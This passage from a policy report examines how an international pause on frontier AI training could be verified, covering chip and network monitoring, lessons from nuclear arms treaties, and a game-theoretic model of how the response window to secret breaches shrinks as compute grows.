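| Meters inside chips | How many calculations a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
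| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a training run went as declared | Among the least developed |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the network recorder. The recorder would capture everything that enters or leaves a data centre but give inspectors only hashes, short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it. Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random, and the owner would feed the original data behind them into a secure computer, which would check that the declared work produced it.

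Checking a small random sample of records would be enough to detect falsification. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months. However, the recorder can't detect a data centre that nobody knows about.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A pause that began in 2027 would have to rely mainly on chip counts and cameras. Where inspectors couldn't tell what chips were doing, the owner could switch the chips off. That is easy to check, but the chips could no longer serve customers.

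### Why research is harder to observe than chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that compute is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large-scale training needs a lot of physical equipment. A better training method may fit in a few pages of code, and its inventor can test it on a cluster too small to detect by satellite.

Each improvement in methods also lets a country do more with the chips it has hidden, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Proposed limits vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with a strict ceiling on a single training run, and the ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a factor of 1,000. The proposal with the lowest ceiling would also require monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s, which nobody could find from outside.

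Reinforcement learning can also be hard to detect, because a model practising tasks can look from outside like one serving customers. Inspectors might confirm that the chips had produced a set of answers without learning whether the company used those answers to improve the model.

### What nuclear treaties could check

The arms limits that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on mostly covered activities each could observe the other carrying out. Their 1963 test ban, which Britain also signed, covered only the places where each country could detect the other's explosions from a distance. It left out underground tests because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. Glenn Seaborg, who then chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, describes in *Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Test Ban* (1981) how Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev would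 accept only two or three. Both countries went on testing underground until the early 1990s.

The missile agreement of 1972 limited silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could photograph, and banned deliberate concealment. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried. START, the arms reduction treaty of 1991, therefore added inspections on the ground. Its successor, New START, allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

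An AI agreement could begin in the same way, by limiting large data centres and leaving small-scale research alone. But the gap would matter more than it did for missiles, because hidden chips, unlike hidden missiles, can do more each time somebody invents a better method.

Inspections didn't protect these treaties from political quarrels. Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, reports a colleague's estimate that an AI deal would have about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years.

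### How the response window shrinks

A 1989 American assessment of START distinguished detecting a violation from judging whether it mattered and responding in time. Gan applies the same distinction to AI. The response window is the time a country has to detect and answer a secret breach before the violator benefits from it.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries stop improving their models. In the main scenario, a Chinese programme that secretly resumed on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, just as if the United States had paused alone. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme that resumed later would catch up faster, even though the gap between declared models had not changed. It would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

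Gan then works out when each country would rather comply. Each gets 2.5 points if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival resumes development too and both get 1.0.

Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of getting away with it is at most (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 68%. If inspectors would discover a breach at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of escaping them for a window of w months is e^(−mw). Keeping that chance at or below 68% requires:

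m ≥ 0.383 / w

The countries will also accept only limited inspections. Each country is 1.5 points better off if both comply than if both race. Gan assumes that monitoring takes away 27 points for each finding a month, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.9, months.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed | Most the countries will pay for |
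|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration rather than estimating them from evidence. Changing these values, or China's research capacity, shifts the date considerably.

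| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| China's own research runs at 27% of the American speed, up from 13% | 8.0 |
| China has as much compute as the United States | Never holds |

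If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement doesn't fail in month 31.8. By then, China would need more time to catch up than remains in the example's 36-month pause, so the planned restart would come first. With equal compute, China would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Such an agreement could start only if monitoring were much cheaper.

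The eight-month figure deserves the most attention because it is based on the research speed that best fits China's compute. A more capable China is harder to hold to an agreement because it can make more progress without American advances.

In this model, countries can be deterred from breaching a pause even when most secret breaches would succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% would succeed. Even if both countries paid for as much monitoring as they were willing to, 51% of breaches that began on the first day would succeed. Reducing that to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring. A government that feared a single successful breach would probably refuse such a deal, although the model counts it as stable.

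The result also assumes that a government gains more from an unanswered breach than from complying. If both governments feared losing control of AI so much that each would comply if it trusted the other to, they would need inspections mainly for reassurance. But a high risk of catastrophe can also weaken deterrence. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk of catastrophe from a race, the United States would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breach by racing. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

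### How much compute could a cheat use?

Plan A estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, while Gan's follower catches up within a year. Overtaking a halted rival is easier than gaining a decisive advantage, but the two estimates also assume different amounts of compute. Gan's follower secretly resumes its normal research programme and uses new chips as they arrive, whereas a cheat under Plan A would have only its hidden chips if the audits worked.

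The plan's analysis of secret projects, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate, about 0.5%, is roughly half the share that the AI Futures Project once attributed to DeepSeek, so a secret project could still be serious.

In the simple catch-up formula with steady research, halving a follower's compute would lengthen its catch-up time only modestly, from 12 months to about 14. But if inspectors tracked every new chip, the secret project's compute could not grow, so compute growth would no longer shrink the window. Controlling new chips could therefore do more to prolong a pause than finding the last few hidden chips, although better methods would still speed up the secret work.

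### Ways to make a pause last longer

Countries can prolong an agreement by making it more valuable to keep. If both countries do the same amount of safety research and inspectors verify it, Gan's agreement holds until month 25.5. The pause then removes more of the danger, so cheating is less tempting and the countries will pay more for inspections. This gain disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

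Responding faster to a breach also helps. A standard that requires inspectors to detect a breach within a year would be adequate in the first month of the pause but not in the 12th, when a cheat could catch up in 8.6 months. Each month needed to restart development shortens the time the agreement can be enforced by about four months. On the same figures, a country that needed three months to start its next training run could rely on the agreement only until about month 7. Enforcing the pause would therefore include keeping staff and software ready for a restart.

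Limiting the number of chips would address the cause of the shrinking window. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, Gan's agreement would last only until month 10.9. If compute didn't grow, the window would stay the same length.

Plan A would let the world's AI compute keep growing during the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that it would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosive burst of AI progress would run about 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the burst would run about 600 times as fast. Plan A accepts this danger because more chips let companies use safer but less efficient methods, and because a secret project can copy an algorithm more easily than it can acquire chips.

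To protect against a collapse, Plan A proposes building American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could quickly destroy the other's. Forethought doubts that a government would do so, because if the United States cheated, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Forethought would first ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later but would struggle to give them up. This would suit a pause of a few years better than Plan A's approach, though more of the progress would come from software, which inspectors find hardest to observe.

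### Inspection can expose secrets

The strongest practical objection is that inspections could reveal what each country most wants to protect. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check an agreement can threaten a country's security. Gan mentions their argument but counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. In the main example, raising the cost of monitoring by about three-quarters rules out an agreement from the start, so even a moderate fear of spying could have the same effect.

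Equipment that shares only hashes would reduce the danger, but each country would suspect the other of tampering with it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for such equipment, notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft proposes that each country use its own processors to check the other's results. Both would need to trust only simple optical parts, which they could take apart. The countries would also have to agree on how to investigate a mismatch, because a hardware fault can look like cheating.

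How much the inspectors need to learn depends on the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives its author's rough guesses for three levels of openness.

| What outsiders learn | Share of AI progress that a secret project could use | Share of safety information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all training code and methods | 38% | 90% |
| Approved reports from isolated auditors | 24% | 40% |
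| An occasional yes or no from isolated auditors | 7% | 0% |

Plan A favours the most open version, because governments that let AI improve must keep judging which advances are safe. Governments that had agreed to a complete halt would mainly need to know whether training had stopped, which could be answered with a yes or no. A halt would therefore expose fewer secrets than a jointly managed slowdown, as long as inspectors could check what every large cluster was doing.
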